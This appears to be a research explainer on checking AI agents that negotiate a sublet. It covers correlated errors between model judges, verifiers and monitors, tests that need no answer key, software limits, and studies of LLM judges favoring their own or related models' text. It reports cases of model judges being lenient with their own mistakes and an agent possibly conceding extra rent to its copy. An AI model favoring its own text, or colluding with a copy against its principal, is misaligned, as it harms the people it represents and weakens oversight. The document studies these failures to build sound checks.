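Ana's and Ben's agents can't expose a misreading they share, so the check has to come from somewhere else. Ana could show the terms to a different model, have an ordinary program compare them with limits she has set, or answer a question herself. A different model is the easiest to add, but it may misread the same term. A program doesn't misread words, because it works only with dates and numbers that somebody has already entered. Ana knows what she meant, but she uses an agent to avoid reading every clause.

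### How often different models make the same mistake

Ordinary pairs of models also tend to make the same mistakes on the leaderboard where Kim and colleagues found the nearly identical Google and Writer models. When two of its 71 models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random picks. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

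Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair were associated with more agreement on wrong answers, holding the other features fixed. On the first leaderboard, coming from the same company added 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, with two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreeing 13.5 points more often. On the second leaderboard, a shared company added 6.6 points, a shared architecture added 7.6, and the same difference in accuracy added 5.0. Ana therefore can't count on getting an independent reader by picking a rival company's best model. Jo and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that much of this overlap comes from questions that are hard for every model, but a second model would still be little help to Ana with a term that is hard in the same way.

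Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The term c_obs is how often two models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. It is calculated by multiplying the probabilities the two models give to the same option, adding up the products for each question, and averaging over all questions. The term c_exp is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the pair agrees as often as those independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

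In the sublet example, two independent agents that are each right 90 percent of the time would agree on 82 percent of terms with two possible meanings. If they actually agree on 92.8 percent, κ is 0.108/0.18, or 0.6, the same as ρ. With three or more possible meanings the scores can differ, because two different wrong answers count as a disagreement in CAPA but as a joint error in ρ.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 percent against 41). The researchers also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

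### Why changing the family changes so little

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on whether claims were true, and compared pairs from the same family with pairs from different families. They took the verdicts from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, rather than from the models' written answers. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both probes in a pair classified as true was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent within them. With a second type, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, while the share was slightly higher across families, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent.

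The earlier joint-error formula has one part that depends only on accuracy and another that also depends on correlation. Switching to a different model family reduces only the second part, as these examples show.

| First reader wrong | Second reader wrong | ρ | Joint errors expected by chance | Added by correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.36 | 4.0% | 5.8% | 9.8% |
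| 20% | 20% | 0.26 | 4.0% | 4.2% | 8.2% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.36 | 2.0% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 30% | 0.26 | 6.0% | 4.8% | 10.8% |

Replacing one reader with a more accurate one from the same family reduces joint errors more here than switching families does. If neither reader became more accurate, the correlation would have to fall to about 0.15 to bring joint errors down to 6.3 percent. As the last row shows, a less correlated second reader can still increase joint errors because it is wrong more often. Gorbett and colleagues found real cases of this. On a set of short factual statements, the least correlated pair of models jointly accepted 4.9 percent of false claims, while the best pair accepted only 0.6 percent.

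Two of the five families contained only one model, a fairly weak one, which could appear only in mixed pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left those families out, the false agreement rate with one type of probe was 8.4 percent both within and across families. With the other type, it was 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so whether two models share a family is a poor guide to how often they will falsely agree.

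Ana could gain more from replacing a copy than these results suggest, because Gorbett and colleagues' same-family pairs were different models, such as a small and a large Llama, and two copies of one model probably share more errors. If two copies are each wrong 20 percent of the time and ρ is 0.6, they are both wrong 13.6 percent of the time. Replacing one with an equally accurate model that lowers ρ to 0.26 would cut that to 8.2 percent. Nobody has repeated the comparison with ambiguous messages, so someone choosing an outside model should run the 200-message test on the candidates.

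### Adding a third reader, or nine

Ana can't replace Ben's agent, but she can add a third reader. Suppose the two copies each misread 10 percent of terms, with an error correlation ρ of 0.6, and an equally accurate outside model has an error correlation of 0.3 with each copy. Both copies are then wrong on 6.4 percent of terms. With these figures, all three readers could be wrong together on anywhere from 0.1 to 3.7 percent of terms, so the outside model might catch between 42 and 98 percent of the copies' shared errors. If the copies' errors all come from a small group of tricky messages, as in the earlier example, all three are wrong on about 2.4 percent of terms, and the outside model catches 63 percent of the shared errors.

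Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs can't determine how often three or more models all fail. He gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent, though with so few such problems the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. A standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. The models all failed together on 12.7 percent of graduate-level science questions that they had to answer in their own words.

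None of these models answered those questions correctly, so neither a vote among them nor a system that picks the best model for each question could have produced a right answer. Chen's limit applies to any method that must return one of the models' answers, so it doesn't apply to a method that can stop and ask Ana.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the formula used earlier for averages, nine such judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. On this test, the panel's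 majority was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 percent. On two similar tests, the best judge beat the panel.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1 percent) were wrong. Independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. Some items were ambiguous enough to divide the 100 people too, so a "wrong" answer was sometimes only a minority view. Such errors still matter to Ana because the models agreed on a reading most people would not have chosen.

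Drawing the judges from different families did little to reduce their correlation. Two models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for models from different companies, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.9 votes. Chen also found only small gaps between pairs from the same family and pairs from different families, with 0.53 against 0.46 on a mixed set of questions and 0.40 against 0.38 on a harder set.

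### What a different model does catch

An outside model looks more useful in studies where it reviews another model's work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* measures the reviewer's verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the sublet, Ana's agent is right 90 percent of the time. The readings that a copy also accepts are right 93.1 percent of the time, a gain of 3.1 points. If the reviewer is instead an equally accurate model whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 with those of Ana's agent, the gain is 5.8 points.

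The 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* showed a similar pattern, since they were lenient with mistakes by models from their own family. Reviewers helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, where checking an answer can be easier than finding it. They helped less with factual recall, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. Interpreting "biweekly" is probably closer to recall, since a reviewer has no steps to retrace.

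In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged all the wrong answers, including its own. Every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even after the analysis accounted for some models being more lenient overall and some models' errors being harder to spot.

Agreement between different models also has some value even when their errors are correlated. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that choosing among a model's candidate answers by the consensus of several models worked better than having the model judge them itself. Consensus did better on all seven sets of questions when DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied the answers. But a panel has more judges than a single model does, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using different models.

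Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared two reviews by the same model with two reviews by different models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted 150 errors in them. One review by a fresh copy of Opus found 56 errors. Adding a review by a second copy found 8 more, while adding a review by GPT-5.4 instead found 29 more. GPT-5.4 may just be the better reviewer. On the 29 items where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and one review from each model found 82, a difference small enough to be chance.

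An automatic matcher decided which planted errors each review had found, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. Even so, the type of work seems to have mattered. On a score that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, Opus did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7 against 37.2 percent) and much worse on the tutorials (24.5 against 42.1 percent). A sublet agreement is more like a tutorial than code. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better than another copy of Opus. Outside reviewers also raised some false alarms because of gaps in their knowledge, such as objecting that a real software feature didn't exist.

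A weak reviewer can also misjudge the work of stronger models. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 failed to identify errors in mathematical work by the stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as an answer key marks down models more accurate than itself, because it rejects correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. An outside model should therefore be about as capable as the agents it checks.

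For the sublet, the outside model should see Ana's own words and reasons, and should list the payment dates before it sees what the agents agreed. A program can then compare that list with the agreed dates. If the outside model sees only the finished agreement, with payments every second Friday, it cannot check whether that schedule matches what Ana meant. Sending it Ana's full briefing would reveal her lowest acceptable rent to another company's service, so she might prefer to leave that figure out.

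### A test that needs no answer key

A principal can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. In Gorbett and colleagues' contradiction test, described earlier, two agents share an error if both accept a claim and its opposite. For the sublet, one claim could be "Ben pays rent at least twice in a normal week" and the other "Ben pays rent less than twice in a normal week". The agents' rate of false agreement is at least the share of claim pairs in which both agents accept both claims.

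An agent that accepts the false claim either accepts the true one as well (A) or rejects it (F, for flip). The rate of false agreement is therefore the sum of four parts:

P(A₁, A₂) + P(A₁, F₂) + P(F₁, A₂) + P(F₁, F₂)

The test measures only the first part.

| Ana's agent accepts | Ben's agent accepts | Shared error? | Does the test count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims | Both claims | Yes | Yes |
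| Both claims | Only the false one | Yes | No |
| Only the false one | Only the false one | Yes | No |
| Only the true one | Only the true one | No | No |

The second row also applies when the agents' roles are reversed. In that row, one agent has contradicted itself, which is a good reason to ask Ana, but it doesn't prove that the other agent is wrong. The last two rows look the same to anyone who doesn't know which claim is true. Ana's and Ben's agents belong in the third row because they consistently misread "biweekly".

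When Gorbett and colleagues applied the test to models' written verdicts, it caught 71 to 98 percent of shared errors, depending on the dataset. Much of that success came from the models' tendency to say yes too often. After a correction for this, the test caught 30 to 78 percent. On the three harder datasets, 8 to 37 percent of what two models jointly accepted was false, but contradictions alone would have proved only 2 to 11 percent false. The test finds fewer errors when models are more consistent, even if they are wrong just as often.

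The result can also depend on a model's settings. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models accepted both correct and incorrect statements more often when they used more reasoning. The pairs also need careful wording. If Ana wants Ben to pay on both Mondays and Thursdays, an agent is right to accept both "Ben pays on Mondays" and "Ben pays on Thursdays," even though they sound like alternatives. The test suits auditing two models before deployment better than approving a particular term in a deal.

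### Rules and limits outside the model

A fixed rule is a comparison that ordinary software makes the same way every time. The software needs the terms of the deal as data. The sublet agreement could have fields for the date of the first payment, the days of later payments, the amount of each payment and the end of the lease. A program could then list every payment, check that a year's payments add up to €10,800, and block the deal if a field is empty.

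Such a program will catch slips in arithmetic, but it can catch the misreading only if the values come from Ana before either agent has interpreted her words. If Ana's agent turns "biweekly" into a payment every 14 days, Ben's agent will enter the same thing. The two forms will match, the total will be right and the program will approve the deal. If Ana instead selects Mondays and Thursdays on a calendar when she briefs her agent, the program can compare the agreed dates with hers and block the deal.

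Software can also enforce limits that the agent can't override. An agent told never to accept less than €900 may misapply that instruction or give it up under pressure. If a program blocks any offer below €900 before it goes out, a persuasive message from the other side can't change that. But the agent can still make concessions within the limit. In the second version of the sublet, Ben's ceiling of €1,100 would not have stopped his agent from conceding an extra €100 a month to its copy.

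A program can control those concessions too if it sets every price. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, designed a system of this kind for freight brokers, who hire trucking companies to carry loads. A language model, if the broker uses one, only translates between ordinary messages and numbers. A formula decides what the broker offers in round t of a negotiation with at most T rounds:

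offer = r_min + (t/T)^(1/β) · (r_target − r_min)

Here r_min is the broker's lowest rate and r_target is the rate it hopes to settle at. The value of β is 3 divided by the gap between the two rates, expressed as a percentage of r_min. If the rates are $2,000 and $2,150, the gap is 7.5 percent and β is 0.4. In a ten-round negotiation, the broker then offers about $2,027 in round five and $2,086 in round eight. If the target is only $2,020, β is 3 and the broker already offers $2,016 in round five, because such a small saving isn't worth losing the truck. The broker can't offer more than a separate maximum rate.

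When the market moves the target during a negotiation, a simple formula can produce an offer that might be lower than the last one, which truckers take as bad faith. The system instead finds the point on the new curve that matches its last offer and continues from there. If its last offer is already above the new target, it holds that offer.

In simulations, Nguyen and colleagues compared this broker with one in which a language model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose the prices. The formula closed 64 percent of deals and the model closed 70 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. In the deals that closed, the formula saved 69 percent of the available price range and the model saved 64 percent. The formula never went back on an earlier offer. The model did so 2.6 times per negotiation, though its instructions didn't forbid it. Against the most stubborn carriers, the formula closed only 4 percent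 of deals, while the model closed 33 percent.

The formula sets prices without reading the carrier's messages, so a friendly tone or a sign that the other agent is a copy can't make its offers more generous. The translation step can still go wrong. If a carrier writes "$2,100 all in", meaning that fuel is included, and the model records $2,100 plus fuel, the formula will use the wrong price. The experiments don't show how often this would happen, because the broker used message templates rather than a language model when it negotiated with carriers run by a language model. Price was also the only term, and the loads were synthetic. A sublet has terms such as who repairs the boiler, which are harder to reduce to a formula.

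Ana could ask a model to write the checking program for her, but the program might contain the same misreading. Such programs also tend to be too strict. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check whether agents had completed their tasks. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79 to 96 percent of invalid solutions but accepted only 21 to 70 percent of valid ones. People will soon be tempted to switch off a check that blocks good deals, so someone should first test it on a few terms known to be acceptable.

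### Choosing what to ask a person

Ana is the best check on a term that she wrote, because she doesn't have to interpret it. Her attention is limited, though, so her agent should ask only when the expected loss from staying silent is greater than the cost of the question:

P(agreed reading is wrong) × loss if it is wrong > cost of asking

Suppose that a question costs Ana €2 of her time and that her answer always settles the matter. When ρ is 0.6, a reading that both agents accept is wrong 6.9 percent of the time, so a question is worth asking whenever more than about €29 is at stake. If Ana treated a copy's confirmation as independent, she would put the chance of error at 1.2 percent and skip every question with less than about €164 at stake. She would therefore miss the questions between those two amounts, which are worth asking.

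The sublet might have these four terms, with invented losses:

| Term | Chance the agreed reading is wrong | Loss if it is wrong | Expected loss | Ask Ana? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bills included" | 6.9% | €600 | €41.40 | Yes |
| "Rent due biweekly" | 6.9% | €200 | €13.80 | Yes |
| "€900 a month" | 0.1% | €1,200 | €1.20 | No |
| "Deposit by the end of the week" | 6.9% | €10 | €0.69 | No |

The first two questions cost €4 and prevent an expected loss of €55.20. The other two, about the rent and the deposit date, would also cost €4 but prevent only €1.89. The rent has the most money at stake, but an exact figure is hard to misread. The deposit date is ambiguous, but a mistake about it would cost little. In practice the probabilities will be rough, and a principal can get most of the benefit by having the agent rank the terms and ask about the top few.

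An outside model can help decide which terms to ask Ana about. Suppose it is the third reader from the earlier example, whose correlation with each copy is 0.3, and the copies' errors again come from a small group of tricky messages. On about 9 percent of terms, the two agents agree but the outside model disagrees. The agents are wrong in 45 percent of those cases, so asking her is worthwhile if more than about €4.50 is at stake. When all three agree, the chance of an error falls to 2.8 percent and the threshold rises to about €71. Her agent should therefore still ask about the bills and the payment dates, even if the outside model agrees.

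Anyone other than Ana, such as a friend or an assistant, would have to interpret her words, just as the models do. People may be more independent readers than models are. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, while nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. But he simulated the human panels by drawing from pooled answers, as if the people were interchangeable, and the same people's majority answers served as the answer key. Both choices probably inflate the estimate for people. A friend who knows about Ana's last subtenant might guess what she means by "biweekly", but asking her is quicker.

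When Ana's agent does ask her, it should have her choose between two schedules, €104 every Monday and Thursday or €415 every second Friday, instead of having her approve the word "biweekly".

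## Testing whether an agent favors text written by its own model

None of these checks tests for favoritism. Ana's agent might understand every term correctly and still treat Ben's offer more generously because a copy of itself wrote it. Most of the evidence for this kind of favoritism comes from experiments in which a language model grades texts or chooses between them, without negotiating.

Researchers have tested whether models favor their own text because developers often use one model to grade answers from others, and such favoritism would distort the results. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested three models on news summaries. They found that a model favored its own summaries more strongly when it was better at recognizing them, which suggested that recognition might cause the preference.

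Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler cause. They measured how familiar a text is to a model by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave each word or word fragment before seeing it. A perplexity of 2 means each one was about as predictable as a coin toss. Models gave low-perplexity texts higher scores than people did, regardless of who wrote them. On this account, a model favors its own text because the wording is familiar, and it would favor similar text from any source. Ana's agent could then favor Ben's messages without recognizing who wrote them.

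### What else can look like favoritism

A model may prefer its own text because that text is better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) controls for this by having three other models score the same answers and comparing their scores with those of the model being tested.

Some judges also score more harshly than others. If Ana's agent gives Ben's message 8 out of 10 and another model gives it 6, her agent may simply give everyone an 8.

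Guessing can produce the same impression. Suppose a judge compares its own wrong answer with a right one on 100 questions that it can't solve. If it guesses, it will pick its own answer about 50 times, and a researcher who counts each of those votes as bias will report a rate of 50 percent. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, correct for this by replacing the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

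self-preference = P(picks its own wrong answer) − P(picks the other model's wrong answer)

If the judge picks the other model's wrong answer 48 times, its self-preference is two percentage points instead of 50.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this correction, using 37,448 comparisons. Judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference that the original methods measured. What remained varied widely:

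| Judge | Task | Picks its own worse answer | Compared with another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points more often |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points more often |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 35.5% | 0.3 points more often |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | 3.8 points less often |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | 17.8 points less often |

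The last row comes from a rerun of the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues. On both sets of news articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose another model's worse summary more often than their own. GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, so that result depends on its judgment. The two large effects at the top come from only 58 and 50 questions, but larger models also kept some self-preference on other tasks.

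### Every model writes and every model chooses

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) uses a test that accounts for both writing quality and differences between judges. In an invented version for the sublet, models A, B and C each write application messages for the same group of tenants. Each model then acts as a selector, choosing between a model's message and one the tenant wrote, with every pair presented in both orders. The table gives the share of choices that went to the model's message.

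| Writer | Selector A | Selector B | Selector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **0.80** | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Model B | 0.66 | **0.70** | 0.64 |
| Model C | 0.58 | 0.60 | **0.61** |

All three selectors choose A's messages most often. Because A writes more appealing messages than C, selector A looks heavily biased toward its own messages when viewed alone, choosing them 80 percent of the time and the others' 62 percent on average. For the same reason, selector C appears biased against its own messages.

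The better comparison keeps the messages the same and changes the selector. A's messages win 80 percent of the time when A chooses and 75 percent on average when B or C does, a difference of five points. The difference is also five points for B's messages, and two for C's. The average, four points, is the own-model premium, γ. The same figure comes from subtracting the mean of the other cells from the mean of the own-model cells:

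γ = 0.703 − 0.663 = 0.04

The underlying model of each cell is

share = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ · 1{i = j} + noise

where μ is the overall average, aᵢ is the appeal of writer i's text to all selectors, bⱼ is selector j's general liking for model-written text, and the γ term applies only when writer and selector are the same model. In a complete table, aᵢ and bⱼ cancel out of the subtraction.

Leaving out this correction can badly distort a result. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied whether judges favor their own model family. When the researchers compared the support each judge gave to different families, Qwen appeared to favor its own family by 16 points, while Yi appeared unbiased. When they kept the answers fixed and compared judges, both showed a preference of 7.6 points for their own family.

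### Could the premium be chance?

A permutation test shuffles the selectors' labels, so that a different selector counts as each writer's "own", and recalculates γ for each arrangement. Three models allow six arrangements, which in the invented table give premiums of 0.040, 0.005, 0, −0.005, −0.015 and −0.025. The true arrangement gives the highest premium, but it would do so one time in six by chance, so the p-value is 0.17. With three models, the p-value cannot be lower than this, however large the premium. With four models it can be as low as 1/24, or 0.042, and with five, 1/120, or 0.008.

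Adding models also makes the estimate more precise, usually by more than adding trials does. Żatuchin gives its standard error as

√[(σ² + p(1 − p)/n) / (k − 1)]

where k is the number of models, n is the number of choices per cell and p is a typical share. The remaining term, σ, measures quirks of particular pairs, such as one selector's liking for another model's bullet points. More choices shrink only p(1 − p)/n, because a quirk recurs in every trial.

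If σ is 0.037, as Żatuchin estimates, and a typical share is 0.7, a test with five models and 200 choices per cell has a standard error of 0.025 and a 66 percent chance of detecting a premium of 0.05. Increasing the choices per cell to 3,000 lowers the standard error only to 0.019 and raises the chance of detection to 85 percent. Ten models with 200 choices per cell give a standard error of 0.016 and a 92 percent chance of detection, with 20,000 choices in total instead of 75,000.

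### A shared taste for model-written text

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five models to choose between pairs of products, scientific papers or films. The two descriptions in each pair were of the same item, one written by a person and the other by a model. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the seller's description to a list of facts, and each model wrote a new advertisement from that list. The five models saw every pair in both orders. A small group of people also chose between the human descriptions and those written by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The table shows how often people and models chose the model-written description.

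| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

For products, most people preferred the human advertisement, while the models strongly preferred the model-written one. The gap between people and models was smaller for papers, and for films it disappeared when GPT-3.5 was the writer. The human figures are rough because only 13 people took part, six for each kind of item, and they were research assistants, not real customers. Laurito and colleagues think model-written prose may have a halo effect, making the item itself seem better. They also suggest that the models may be reacting to signs of a human writer's class, race or nationality, which model-written text lacks.

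Because the same five models wrote and chose, the data also allow the own-model test. Żatuchin ran it in a reanalysis of 21,828 choices, published in October 2026:

| Item | Own-model cells | Other cells | Premium (γ) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | 0.24 |
| Papers | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | 0.74 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | 0.07 |
| All three | | | +0.019 | 0.14 |

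The pooled premium is 0.019, with a 95 percent interval of −0.008 to 0.046, so it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The model that wrote the text chose it more often than any other model did in only 4 of 15 cases, and chance would produce three. Every selecting model chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77 percent of the time. These models seem to favor model-written text in general, with little or no extra preference for their own.

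The test had a 97 percent chance of detecting a pooled premium of five points, so an average effect of that size is unlikely. It could easily have missed a premium of two or three points. The five models also date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin discloses a business interest. He runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and his clients would care whether all models have the same preferences. Anyone can check his figures against Laurito and colleagues' public data.

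Differences between pairs made the cells vary far more than they would from random sampling alone. A standard regression on individual choices ignores those differences and treats every choice as separate evidence. It gives a highly significant premium, almost four times its standard error, which would have led to the opposite conclusion.

The order of the two texts can also hide a preference or create a false one. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions about 20 percentage points less often than the other selectors chose them. In 72 percent of those pairs, however, its choice depended only on which text came first. In the rest, it chose its own text two percentage points more often than the others did. Showing both orders doesn't remove this problem, because a selector that always takes the first text will choose its own 50 percent of the time, whatever its preference.

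### When a model's text repeats its own beliefs

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, found stronger signs that models favor their own text. They gave four models factual questions, each with one passage from Wikipedia and one written by a model. Only one of the two passages led to the right answer. One question was what the Allies called the German "Siegfried Line" of the First World War. The Wikipedia passage gave the correct name, the Hindenburg Line, while the model-written one gave "Westwall" and described fortifications from the 1930s.

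The models relied heavily on model-written passages even when these were wrong. On one set of questions where only Wikipedia led to the right answer, GPT-4 got 18 percent right when it also saw its own passage. Tan and colleagues measured the preference as

(G − W) / (G + W)

where G is the share of answers that followed the model-written passage and W is the share that followed Wikipedia. Żatuchin calculated an own-model premium of 0.148 from these results, with the lowest p-value that four models allow, 0.042. Since this scale runs from −1 to 1, the premium corresponds to about seven percentage points of choices.

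A passage that a model writes from memory repeats what the model learned in training. The model may therefore follow the passage because the content matches that training, regardless of who wrote it. Laurito and colleagues' experiment largely avoids this problem because both product descriptions draw on the same facts.

Tan and colleagues tried to remove the effect of prior belief by keeping only questions where the model's answer from memory differed from both passages. Applying the same formula to their figures for those questions still gives a premium of about 0.10, so prior belief seems to explain only part of the premium. However, swapping the labels of the two Llama models raises it to 0.11. The remaining premium therefore looks more like a preference for text from related models than for a model's own text.

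Shared beliefs may affect Ana more than any preference her agent has for familiar prose. Suppose Ben's agent writes that similar flats rent for €850, while a current listing site shows €950. If the model both agents run learned the lower figure in training, Ana's agent may trust Ben's agent over the site. It would be repeating a shared error, and might do so even if Ben had typed the message himself.

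### Being told who wrote it

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested newer models on a task that involved no writing style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale for originality, coherence and two other qualities. The selections were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model for half of them, compared with a tenth by guessing.

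Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores than they gave the other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

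The controls assume that every judge marks down weak work equally, so those two judges could have created the false effect by failing to mark down their own weak selections. Leaving out judges can make an unwelcome result disappear, but a second analysis that kept all ten and let self-preference vary between them also found no significant average effect.

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. Each pair contained one of the judge's own selections and one of another model's, which the judge had rated about equally. A selection labeled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher than one attributed to "another language model", whether or not the label was true. The actual source had no measurable effect. Six of the ten judges both raised scores for selections labeled as their own and lowered scores for those attributed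 to another model. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

The effect was smaller for research proposals, where the "own" label added about 0.2 points to the overall score on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. These judges had no principal and no stake in the outcome, so the result doesn't show that an agent would concede more after the other side says it runs the same model.

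### Studies that still find a preference

A September 2026 study by Awuni and colleagues provides some of the best evidence that judges also favor text from related models. Judges from four open model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) made 9,312 judgments comparing pairs of answers to 194 prompts. No judge saw its own text. The judges gave their own family's answers 55.1 percent of the support, where judges with no family preference would have averaged 50 percent. They favored those answers by 6.7 points more than other judges did, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

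The wording of answers from a judge's own family was more familiar to that judge, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for other answers. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61 percent, while controlling for people's judgments of quality didn't reduce it. This fits Wataoka and colleagues' account, though familiar text could also have been better in ways that the controls missed.

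Whether the pattern extends beyond these four families is less certain. Shuffling the labels within prompts gave a p-value of 0.0002, but a cruder test that shuffled the family labels gave 0.038. In Laurito and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose each other's text slightly less often than Żatuchin's model predicted, though one pair of related models is weak evidence about families in general.

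The two experiments also differed in what was being compared. Laurito and colleagues' selectors chose between a model's text and a person's, and their strong shared preference for the model's text decided many of those choices. Awuni and colleagues' judges chose between two model-written answers. A shared preference for model-written text can't favor one of those answers over the other in the same way, so a small preference for a judge's own model family may have had more influence.

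Individual models can differ far more than these averages suggest. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models compare their own answers with other models' answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as equal in quality. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when comparing two other models' work. Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

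LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers in 74 percent of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19 percent, compared with a baseline of 42 percent. Across all 20 models, the models favored their own answers by an average of less than two percentage points. Some of the large differences may reflect writing style, because the baseline doesn't show whether other judges also liked LongCat's answers or disliked Claude's. Even so, the near-zero average is weak evidence that any particular model is neutral.

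The other studies Żatuchin surveys also had mixed results. Guey and Bougault found no self-preference in four mid-tier model families when software could check the answers, though they couldn't rule out effects smaller than 13 points. Philipp and colleagues compared model judges with doctors and found that the judges favored related models by 6.6 points in the GPT family and 11.5 in the Gemma family. Overall, the evidence suggests a small average preference that depends on the model and the task and often extends to related models.

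### Reading offers from the other side

Suppose Ana's agent is choosing between Ben and another tenant, Carla, who offer the same rent and dates. If Carla writes her own application and Ben's agent writes his, Ben may have a considerable advantage. Laurito and colleagues' results suggest that most of that advantage would remain even if his agent ran a different model from Ana's. If an agent from another model family writes Carla's application, Awuni and colleagues' average suggests that Ana's agent might choose Ben about 55 times in 100 instead of 50.

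Those figures apply only when the offers are otherwise equal. If Carla offered €50 a month more, the writing should matter less, though none of these experiments varied the price. If Ben is the only applicant, her agent's preference for his agent's writing harms Ana only if her agent also accepts worse terms, which the experiments didn't measure.

The order in which the agent reads the applications could matter more than who wrote them. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, their judges changed their choice in 55 percent of pairs. Ana's agent should compare applications in both orders and show her any pair for which its choice changes.

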